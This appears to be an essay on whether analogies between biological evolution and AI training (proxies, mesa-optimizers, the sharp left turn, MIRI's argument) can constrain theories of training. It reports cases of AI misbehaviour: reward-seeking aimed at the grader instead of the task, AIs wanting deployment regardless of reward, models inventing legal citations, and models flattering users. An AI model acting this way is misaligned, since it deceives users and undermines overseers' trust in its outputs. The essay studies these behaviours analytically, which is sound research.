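# Evolutionary analogies in AI safety: do they constrain theory or only suggest ideas?

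## Natural selection and AI training: the two processes compared

Writers on AI safety often use biological evolution to reason about AI systems. Their best-known argument starts from the fact that natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, but humans came to want food, sex, company and status for their own sake, and many use contraception. They infer that an AI system may likewise end up wanting something other than what its training pushed it towards.

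It is an open question whether comparing natural selection with AI training can limit which theories of training are acceptable, or can only suggest theories that must be tested by other means. Both views appear in the literature. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence and treats human evolution as evidence. He calls humans "the only case we know about" and argues that this case alone is enough to defeat any proposal that relies on a system simply adopting the goal of its training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the same example far more cautiously. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they do not expect it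 to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that an outcome is possible but leaves its frequency open.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ from one another, which is variation. Some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment, which is a difference in fitness. And offspring take after their parents, which is heredity. (In the 1970 wording the thing that offspring inherit is fitness itself. By 1978 Lewontin had changed this to the traits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out.)

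Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. Their pups inherit the long legs and breed in turn, and after enough generations long legs are common. This happens without foresight and without anyone choosing which wolves breed.

The conditions also don't refer to genes, or even to organisms. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage. Fitness therefore always depends on the environment, which matters a good deal for the analogy.

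Fitness in the simplest sense is the number of offspring that bearers of a variant can expect to leave. Biologists who study social behaviour use a broader measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring plus its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Helping a full sister raise two children she would otherwise have lost counts as much as having one child of one's own. Writers on AI usually have this broader measure in mind when they ask what evolution "trained" humans for.

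### How engineers train a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Engineers choose a training objective, a quantity such as prediction error or reward, and run an automated procedure that adjusts the parameters to lower or raise it.

The procedure is gradient descent: training that repeatedly changes a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error on sampled data. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes, likens it to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark with a ball. Position on the ground stands for the parameters and height for the error. Let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. In symbols, each parameter $\theta_i$ changes by

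$$\Delta\theta_i = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $J$ is the error and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Suppose a network had one parameter and its error were $(\theta-3)^2$. At $\theta=0$ the error is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76; the next step takes it to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69. A real network goes through the same arithmetic for every parameter at once.

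Gradient descent only moves downhill from its current position, so it can stop in a dip that is not the lowest point. Each step normally uses a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, so the slope is an estimate. The procedure can pick up any pattern that lowers the error on those data. In Hanada's example, a program learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and several huskies in its data happen to stand in snow. The parameters can settle, at least for a time, on the rule that snow means dog.

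Engineers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of books, websites and encyclopedia articles. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so the error is 2.30 if that probability was 0.1 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Gradient descent lowers the average error. After pretraining alone, the model just continues text. Hanada remarks that it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

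Reinforcement learning comes next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes it as a standard stage whose share of computing power is growing fast. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update shifts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer to a sum, or a second network, called a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

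The simplest mathematical form of this is the policy gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\bar R$ is the average reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over responses that the model itself writes. Pretraining also uses the second factor on the right, but here the text comes from the model and is weighted by the reward. Soubki and colleagues used a version that measures each reward relative to its group's average. Suppose a model answers a sum eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group average is 0.25, so each right answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25.

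### Inner optimisers, proxies and distribution shift

Hanada's notes include a standard hypothetical about a badly chosen reward. A developer rewards a cleaning robot whenever it detects no rubbish, and the robot breaks its own camera. The objective doesn't match what the developer wanted, and researchers call the task of closing that gap outer alignment. The argument from evolution concerns a different problem, which can arise even when the objective is exactly right.

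Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a system is optimised for and what it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does no searching. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally, as a chess program does when it compares future positions. An inner optimiser (their word is "mesa-optimizer") is a trained system that is itself an optimiser. The training procedure is also an optimiser, and the two need not have the same objective. Inner alignment is agreement between their objectives.

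Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose training has a fixed budget of optimisation, $P$, to spread over $N$ kinds of situation that each call for a different response. Installing a capacity to search costs $f(x)$ once and then adds $x$ in every situation. The total available per situation is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

and as $N$ grows, the first term shrinks while the second stays put. Varied tasks therefore favour systems that can work things out on the spot. Their biological illustration is the difference between plants, which get by on simple fixed responses, and animals with nervous systems. They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and that with no precise general definition of "optimiser" it is hard to check whether a given network is one.

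Food is an everyday example of a mismatch. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) notes that people seek out sweet and fatty flavours, which were once reliable signs of good nutrition. These flavours are a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the training objective during training and that the system pursues instead. As long as sweetness meant ripe fruit, nobody could have distinguished a creature that wanted nutrition from one that wanted sweetness. The two separated when factories began producing junk food, which is sweet but not nutritious. This is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later.

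Hubinger and colleagues describe the same structure in a system that an engineer could build. The system learns to get through mazes and earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so pursuing "reach a door" earns the same score as pursuing "reach something red", and more training on those mazes cannot separate the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the system may use its navigation skill to reach the red objects instead of the doors.

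### The usual mapping

People who compare evolution with AI training generally pair off the parts as follows.

| In biology | In AI training | Shared role | Standing of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Parameters | Holds what the process has built up so far | Disputed: a genome shapes a brain only indirectly |
| Organism | Trained model | Acts, and does well or badly | Mostly accepted |
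| Brain | Model at run time | Produces behaviour from moment to moment | Disputed: a brain also learns throughout life |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | Training objective | Separates success from failure | Disputed: fitness may not be a target at all |
| Generation | Update | One round of the process | Disputed: a generation renews a population, an update alters one network |
| Ancestral environment | Training data | The situations that shaped the result | Mostly accepted, though the contents differ greatly |

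Some of these doubts come from people who rely on the analogy. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution selects strings of DNA, whereas deep learning sets the network's weights directly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, compares the quantities involved. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or some 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, while training adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text.

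Writers disagree about the brain row. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* matches gradient descent to evolution and reserves the word "learning" for what a finished model picks up from its prompt. Others match gradient descent to the learning a brain does within one lifetime, which would make the genome the counterpart of the engineers' choices about how to train. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects to the fitness pairing. Several of the pairings depend on how similar the two processes are mathematically, and the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank holds that they share a mathematical structure.

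### Where writers have used the comparison

The analogy has mainly been used to predict the goals of AI systems. The argument is that training, like selection, leaves a system with proxies for the original target, and that a more capable system will find ways to satisfy those proxies without serving the target. *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, responds to the objection that many humans do want children by noting that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay donors.

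A newer concern uses evolutionary vocabulary to describe a different failure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning pushes models towards reward-seeking, which means aiming at whatever the grader rewards instead of at the intended task, because keeping track of the grader helps a model get reward under almost any reward function. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the wider category of "fitness-seekers", which also includes AIs that want to be deployed regardless of reward. Neither kind of AI closely resembles humans who use contraception, because those humans disregard genetic fitness, the counterpart of reward, while a reward-seeker aims directly at reward.

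*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) also uses the comparison to predict sudden gains in ability. Soares expects that at some point an AI's skills will start to work far outside its training and its alignment will fail to keep up, which Soares calls the sharp left turn. Soares bases this on human history. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry, as they could not reason about inclusive fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they still eat because they are hungry, and they invented condoms. They also went to the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Yudkowsky adds that contraception and the rest of modern technology arrived late and in one burst, too fast for selection to respond.

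Arguments about competition among AI systems claim that the systems themselves literally undergo natural selection. The table does not apply to these arguments. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because they will vary, some will do better than others in a competitive economy, and later systems will inherit features from earlier ones. The worry is that, if these conditions hold, selfish and dominant systems will spread, whatever goals their developers tried to train into them.

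## When an analogy can constrain a theory

An argument by analogy starts with two things that are alike in some respects and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Philosophers call the better-known thing the source and the other the target, so in the argument from evolution natural selection is the source and AI training is the target. Such arguments range from excellent to worthless. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Paul Bartha cites a weak one, Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Reid pointed out that the other planets circle the Sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants as well.

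Counting similarities doesn't separate good analogical arguments from bad ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. According to Bartha, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical inference. Philosophers do have some good questions to ask about a particular analogy.

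### Known similarities, known differences and everything else

Most of the vocabulary comes from Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science who wrote about models in the 1960s and took several terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities between source and target, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of facts about the source that nobody has yet checked in the target, so any prediction has to come from it.

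Properties move between these groups as people learn more. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, whose total amount stays constant. For a while nobody knew whether the total amount of heat did too. When physicists found that it did not, this property became part of the negative analogy. Hesse thought this made the whole comparison unacceptable, because a constant total is so central to the theory of fluids.

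Hesse also separated material analogy from formal analogy. A material analogy rests on similarities that people can observe before they have a theory, such as the likeness between an echo and a reflection. A formal analogy holds when the same mathematics describes both things. Ohm's law for current in a wire and Poiseuille's law for the smooth, steady flow of a viscous fluid through a pipe are

$$\Delta v = iR \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta p = \dot V k$$

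where $\Delta v$ is the voltage difference, $i$ the current and $R$ the wire's resistance, while $\Delta p$ is the pressure difference, $\dot V$ the volume of fluid that flows per second and $k$ a constant that depends on the pipe's dimensions and the fluid's viscosity. Whatever follows from the equation alone is true of both. If you double the pressure you double the flow, just as doubling the voltage doubles the current. But nothing else carries over. Water pours out of a cut pipe, and electricity does not pour out of a cut wire. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had this kind of comparison in mind when he defined a physical analogy, in a passage that Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*, quotes, as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another".

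Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument: there must be some material analogy, the known similarities must be causally connected with the predicted feature in the source, and no essential property of the source may already belong to the negative analogy. Bartha thinks all three are too strict. Mathematicians get good results from purely formal analogies. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and correctly predicted from them that pointed rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and the attraction to points. Bartha also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the particular conclusion. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), which examines the economist Irving Fisher's models of money, argues that Hesse's account also neglects the role of the negative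 analogy in building models.

### Which similarities count

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a different way to choose in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She argued that an analogy carries over relations between objects and drops the objects' own attributes. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Some relations drop out too. The Sun is heavier and hotter than the planets, but only "heavier" carries over to the nucleus, because mass belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion, and heat does not. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

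This theory describes how people interpret an analogy. Whether the resulting inference is plausible is a separate question, as Gentner notes, and a close match can support the wrong conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha gives the example of microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But ancient Mars was more likely to have had life, because cold works against life. So being able to pair genome with parameters and organism with trained model is little evidence that inferences between evolution and machine learning are plausible.

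Bartha's own test has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature, such as a causal link, a proof or a strong correlation. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would prevent it.

His example comes from geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area, one should look at why the result for rectangles is true. The two sides of the rectangle have a fixed sum, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. For a box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, the fixed surface area fixes the sum of $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$, and the product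 of those three numbers is the square of the volume. The same reasoning holds for three numbers, so the cube has the largest volume. Someone who noticed only that boxes look like rectangles would have made the same guess with much less justification.

For evolution, the prior association would have to be roughly that selection acts on what an animal does, not on why it does it, so motives that happened to produce the right behaviour survive. The potential for generalisation then depends on whether gradient descent also leaves motives unchanged as long as the behaviour is right.

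### Darwin's argument from animal breeding

In biology's most famous analogy, Darwin reasoned from a designed process to an undesigned one. Breeders of pigeons, dogs and cattle choose which animals reproduce, and the breed changes over generations. Darwin argued that nature produces the same kind of change without a breeder. In Hesse's terms, the comparison is as follows.

| Animal breeding | Wild populations | Part of the analogy |
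|---|---|---|
| Individuals differ | Individuals differ | Positive |
| Offspring resemble their parents | Offspring resemble their parents | Positive |
| Some animals leave more offspring than others | Some animals leave more offspring than others | Positive |
| A person chooses the parents with an aim in mind | Nobody chooses | Negative |
| Decades or centuries | Millions of years | Negative |
| Selection greatly alters a breed | Does selection produce new species? | Neutral |

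Natural selection has no breeder, and that difference blocks some inferences from artificial selection. Greyhounds suit the purposes of the people who bred them, but it doesn't follow that wolves suit somebody's purposes too. The difference doesn't undermine Darwin's conclusion, which was about accumulated change. A breeder's aim contributes to that change only by making some animals leave more offspring than others, and hunger or cold can do the same. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin narrowed the gap further with what he called unconscious selection, in which people alter a breed by keeping their best animals, without planning to alter it.

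Darwin thought the analogy with domestic breeds gave natural selection only slight support. In a letter of May 1860 to the botanist John Henslow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that the analogy, together with what naturalists knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then proposed to see whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, and he thought it did. On this account, the analogy made the hypothesis worth testing, and the rest of its support had to come from the facts it explained. Bartha notes that some scholars reject this account of Darwin's reasoning.

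The argument about AI runs in the opposite direction, from a process without a designer to one whose engineers can inspect the result, change the objective and train again. That difference matters far more to the conclusion that engineers will end up with a system full of proxies than to the conclusion that selection *can* leave a creature with them, which it hardly affects.

### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

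Darwin's letter separates two jobs that philosophers call discovery and justification. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. This resemblance led Schaumann to guess that meperidine might also relieve pain, but the justification came from trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans, which showed that it did.

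Some philosophers think analogies only ever suggest ideas. On their view, as Botting describes it, an analogy helps someone find a general claim, and that claim then justifies the inference. For example, once you know that every compound with a certain chemical feature relieves pain, you no longer need the comparison with morphine to infer that a new compound with that feature does too. An analogy can also mislead researchers for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the regular frequencies of a vibrating instrument. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

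There is also a technical objection to treating an analogy as evidence. On the Bayesian account, which represents belief as probability, evidence $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ if learning $E$ makes $H$ more probable, given everything else one knows. But the facts in an analogy are usually already known, so one cannot learn them and thereby make $H$ more probable. The objection applies to the argument from evolution, because people knew that humans use contraception long before anyone had a theory of AI training. Bartha concludes that a good analogy shows that a hypothesis is worth testing, which justifies giving it a non-negligible starting probability. Hesse, by contrast, thought that some material analogies could confirm a hypothesis.

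Someone might reply that people don't need new evidence to change their minds if they have only just noticed that an old fact bears on the question. Bartha allows for this too, though he remarks that no clear rules govern such changes of mind.

### Comparing mechanisms

Biologists face the same problem when they test a drug on rats. Their simplest policy is to assume that what happens in the animal will happen in people unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel criticised this policy in *Across the Boundaries*, and Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out the odd consequence that the less anyone knows about the two species, the fewer reasons they have for doubt and the easier the inference becomes.

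Scientists can try to justify extrapolating from rats to humans by checking that the same mechanism operates in both, but they then face what Steel called the extrapolator's circle. If they know enough about humans to be sure the mechanism is the same, they don't need the rats, and if they don't know enough, they can't justify relying on the rats. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that several methods econometricians use to carry results from one population to another have the same problem.

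Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers break the causal chain into stages, ask at which stages the two species are most likely to differ, and compare them there. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats. Studies had failed to find the same effect in mice, and nobody could ethically dose people to see which rodent they resembled. So researchers looked at how the body processes the poison. The early steps were similar in all three species. At a later step mice detoxified the compound very effectively, and rats and humans did not. Researchers also found the same characteristic mutation in rats and in human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat was the better guide. (Some studies do report tumours in infant mice, so the contrast between the rodents may be less sharp than this suggests.)

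Comparing a few well-chosen stages was enough, so nobody had to trace the whole process in humans. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies for carrying results from animals to people and ranks them on the same principle, that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are alike. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) treats Steel's method as a more detailed form of the older reasoning from analogy, and allows for some extrapolation without it.

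This circularity is less of a problem for AI than for medicine in one respect, because researchers can train a model however they like and look inside it. It becomes more of a problem again when the question is about systems more capable than any that exist.

### Fluid black holes

Physicists face an extreme version of this problem with black holes, which they cannot experiment on. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit faint thermal radiation. For the black holes that astronomers detect, it would be far too weak to pick out from the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying a fluid instead. If water drains away faster than sound travels through it, sound from beyond a certain point cannot get back out, much as light cannot escape a black hole. Under the right conditions, the equations for sound in these "dumb holes" have the same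 form as Hawking's. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the acoustic counterpart of Hawking radiation in a state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate. Is his result a reason to believe that black holes radiate?

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) showed in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* that matching equations are not enough for a laboratory result to support the black-hole model. If the assumptions behind the fluid model are independent of those behind the black-hole model, success in the laboratory leaves the probability of the black-hole model unchanged. It can change that probability if the models share an assumption, $X$, that physicists are unsure about and that makes both models more likely to be right. Both calculations rely on wavelengths so short that the theories behind them break down. $X$ is the assumption that physics on these tiny scales makes little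 difference to the result in either a fluid or a black hole, and Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave theoretical reasons to think it is true.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Let $X$ have a probability of 0.6. Suppose the black-hole model is right with probability 0.9 if $X$ is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives it 0.62 overall. Suppose also that the fluid experiment succeeds with probability 0.8 if $X$ is true and 0.3 if not. After a success,

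$$P(X\mid E)=\frac{0.6\times 0.8}{0.6\times 0.8+0.4\times 0.3}=0.8$$

and the black-hole model rises to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$. A second success, in a different fluid, takes it to 0.84. No number of fluids will take it past 0.9, because even complete certainty about $X$ gets no further than that. Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation. They also proved that a laboratory system whose physics people already understand well teaches them less about black holes than one that they understand poorly, since a success there is less of a surprise.

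Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reject the idea that these experiments can confirm Hawking radiation in black holes. The experiments can bear on black holes only if the theory behind Hawking's calculation describes black holes and tiny-scale physics doesn't matter there. In their view, a discovery of Hawking radiation ought to confirm both conditions, so nobody may assume them in advance. The Bayesian mathematics is correct, but Dardashti and colleagues grant that it doesn't validate the method by itself. It only shows what follows for someone who already gives $X$ a middling probability and accepts that $X$ links the two systems. The dispute is over who is entitled to do that. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) raises the possibility that the evidence for $X$ is still too thin, in which case present experiments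 may offer only ordinary analogical support. Evans and Thébault have replied to Crowther and colleagues, and *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) describes the dispute as ongoing.

Someone who wants to use evolution as evidence about AI also needs an $X$. One candidate is that any process that evaluates a system only by its behaviour tends to leave proxies in place. The human case adds nothing if you are already certain of this claim or if you think it is irrelevant to gradient descent.

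### Four strengths of use

People use analogies to make claims of four different strengths, and much of the disagreement over evolutionary analogies comes from critics attacking a stronger or weaker claim than the one being made.

At its weakest, an analogy is an illustration that helps readers understand a claim that has other support. An analogy is only an illustration if deleting it leaves the claim just as well supported. Hanada's ball in a dark valley, for example, makes gradient descent easier to picture, but the formula for the parameter update doesn't depend on the analogy.

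An analogy can suggest a hypothesis about its target. It succeeds in this role if one can state the hypothesis, and an experiment that could refute it, without mentioning the source. Schaumann's guess about meperidine easily meets this standard, as does the suggestion that a system trained on red doors will go after red things. Evolution may have inspired the second hypothesis, but researchers can test it in a maze.

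Using an analogy as evidence is a stronger use of it, because the source is supposed to change the probability of a claim about the target before anyone has tested the target. The arguer has to name the shared factor and say how much more likely the observation in the source is if that factor is present than if it is absent. In the example with invented numbers, the ratio was 0.8 to 0.3. A ratio of one to one would not change the probability. An arguer who can't name a shared factor has a hypothesis and should test it.

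The strongest use of an analogy is to constrain a theory, so that any theory contradicting the analogy's conclusion must be rejected. An analogy can justify this in two ways. The first is through a known rule that fixes the answer in both cases. Suppose a used car's price to a given buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars agree on all of these and the buyer paid £9,000 for one, then any theory on which the other is worth £4,000 to that buyer is wrong. Engineers rely on a rule of this kind when they use water in pipes to predict the stresses in a twisted structure, because the same equations govern both, within the limits of the idealisation. Bartha objects that such rules are rare, and that establishing one is at least as hard as justifying the analogy directly.

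The source of an analogy can also constrain a theory if the theory itself covers the source. A theory on which every rodent that eats aflatoxin gets liver cancer has to hold for mice as well as rats. Mice that eat it without getting cancer are then a direct counterexample, and no analogy is needed. When Yudkowsky treats human evolution as enough to defeat a whole class of proposals, he is claiming that it constrains theory, and that claim has to pass one of these two tests.

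### What one case can prove

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Suppose someone claims that training for X always yields a system that wants X, and uses "training" broadly enough to include natural selection. If humans do not want what natural selection selected for, that claim is false. But humans are not a counterexample to the narrower claim that gradient descent on a well-chosen objective yields a system that wants that objective, because gradient descent did not produce humans.

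A single case also says very little about frequency. Let $r$ be the rate at which training processes produce systems whose goals diverge from the objective, and suppose that at the start every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The expected rate is then 1/2. One observed divergence makes each value of $r$ more credible in proportion to $r$, so the probability density becomes $2r$, and the new expected rate is

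$$\int_0^1 r\cdot 2r\,dr=\frac{2}{3}$$

That shift is real but small. There is still a 1 in 4 chance that the rate is below a half, and a 1 in 16 chance that it is below a quarter. The starting estimate matters as much as the observation. Someone who had already seen eight training runs without a divergence would start at 1/10 and, after the same observation, move only to 2/11, or about 0.18.

The calculation also assumes that nobody picked the case because it diverged. If I search through a hundred processes and report the one that went wrong, you learn little more than that the rate is above zero.

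Then there is relevance. Suppose you think there is only a 30 percent chance that the rate for natural selection is also the rate for AI training, and that otherwise the two have nothing to do with each other. The expected rate for AI becomes

$$0.3\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.7\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.55$$

so the human case has moved it by five percentage points. More cases from biology would not rescue the argument. Even if evolution had produced a thousand intelligent species and every one had diverged, the figure would stop just short of $0.3\times1+0.7\times\tfrac12=0.65$. To get beyond that, you would have to learn something about whether the two processes work alike, or look at trained systems themselves.

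## The view that human evolution is evidence a theory of training must fit

Yudkowsky and Soares think they know why humans ended up with goals other than reproduction, and they think the same cause operates in AI training. If they are right, human evolution is much stronger evidence than one case drawn from an unknown range of processes. Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and Soares extended it that year in the post on the sharp left turn. MIRI put a shorter version, *The Problem*, on its website in February 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September and includes a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For".

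### The argument about goals

The argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence by optimising something from the outside, with no understanding of the result.
2. It selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, but it gave them other goals, such as food, sex and status, which happened to go along with fitness.
3. Those goals and fitness came apart once human abilities and surroundings had changed enough.
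4. Gradient descent also improves a system's outward performance without checking which goals produce it.
5. So anyone who believes that training reliably instils its objective has to explain why humans are an exception.

The conclusion places a burden on optimists, but it doesn't establish which goals an AI system will have or how likely a bad outcome is.

Yudkowsky expected critics of the comparison to point out that gradient descent passes more information into a system than selection does. He answers, in the copy of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, that they give great weight to cases in which no optimiser produced a general intelligence and little weight to the one case in which an optimiser did. But the number of such successes depends on what counts as a case. There would be billions if raising a child were also a "real example of intelligence being developed", a question Richard Ngo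 raised in reply to Soares's post.

In the second step, it isn't obvious why selection failed to give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement. Squirrels that had a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to have offspring might do even better, because it would choose safer and more memorable places. A few studies found that real squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of their nuts. But such a plan requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating. The squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters before any of them had one, so selection could only favour behaviour that already worked without it.

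Yudkowsky and Soares think our taste for sugar arose in the same way. Linking a sweet taste to an existing reward system takes a small genetic change. Building a concept of nutrition and linking the reward to that takes a much larger one, and our ancestors had to eat before it could have evolved.

This suggests that any process that improves a system step by step, and keeps whatever helps immediately, will install crude drives before the system can understand what the process is selecting for. Soares applied this to neural networks in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking interview with Spencer Greenberg. A network starts with more or less random parameters and "has to start working okay while it's dumb". The drives that help it early on become entangled with everything it learns later, and developers can't easily remove them. In *The Problem*, MIRI concedes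 that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple, barely adequate solutions first and then build on them.

The argument depends mostly on this claim about the order of learning. Gradient descent's blindness to goals isn't enough, because a blind process could still usually produce the right goal if that goal were the easiest to reach.

Language models differ from squirrels because they can learn the relevant concept before they are rewarded for acting on it. During pretraining a model sees countless descriptions of people helping one another, whereas no squirrel ever had a concept of fitness that selection could have attached a drive to. Soares replies that pretraining leaves drives of its own. A model asked for a legal brief may invent the cases it cites, even after the user has told it to admit ignorance. Soares guesses that an impulse to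 produce text like a real lawyer's overpowers the later training to follow instructions, since a brief with invented cases looks far more like a real brief than "I don't know" does. Soares admits that nobody can check this by reading the network. Later training that gave too little credit for "I don't know" would produce the same behaviour without any drive left over from pretraining.

Flattery is the other main example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers often rewarded models for flattering users and so produced something like an impulse to flatter, which becomes dangerous when a user is close to psychosis. Greenberg suggested that such a model might simply be getting good ratings, as its developers asked. Soares replied that the distinction is blurry, partly because the training data don't separate helping people from pleasing them. If the reward did favour flattery, the model learned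 its objective and the developers chose the wrong one, whereas human evolution is supposed to show that training can go wrong even when the objective is right.

### People who want children

Many humans want children, and some critics conclude from this that evolution did fairly well. Soares responded in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) by separating two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that humans don't literally maximise their genetic fitness. The second is that the future would be bad if an AI cared about goodness only in the way we care about fitness. Soares hoped nobody would dispute the first and accepted that the second was open to argument.

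For the former, he offers a thought experiment in which somebody proposes to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that will spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you wanted only genetic fitness, this would be close to the best offer you could get, but hardly anyone would take it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add a gentler case, in which doctors could replace all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery that prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted to accept, which would mean that parents care about their children and not about their children's genes.

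These cases are persuasive about what humans want, but the claim about AI also requires a small difference between two goals to become a large one as a system gains power. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by arguing that whenever a new technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tastier food or sex without pregnancy, people have accepted it, whatever it did to their fitness. That is a fair description of contraception. The DNA treatment, however, is only a prediction, so it can illustrate the pattern but isn't further evidence for it.

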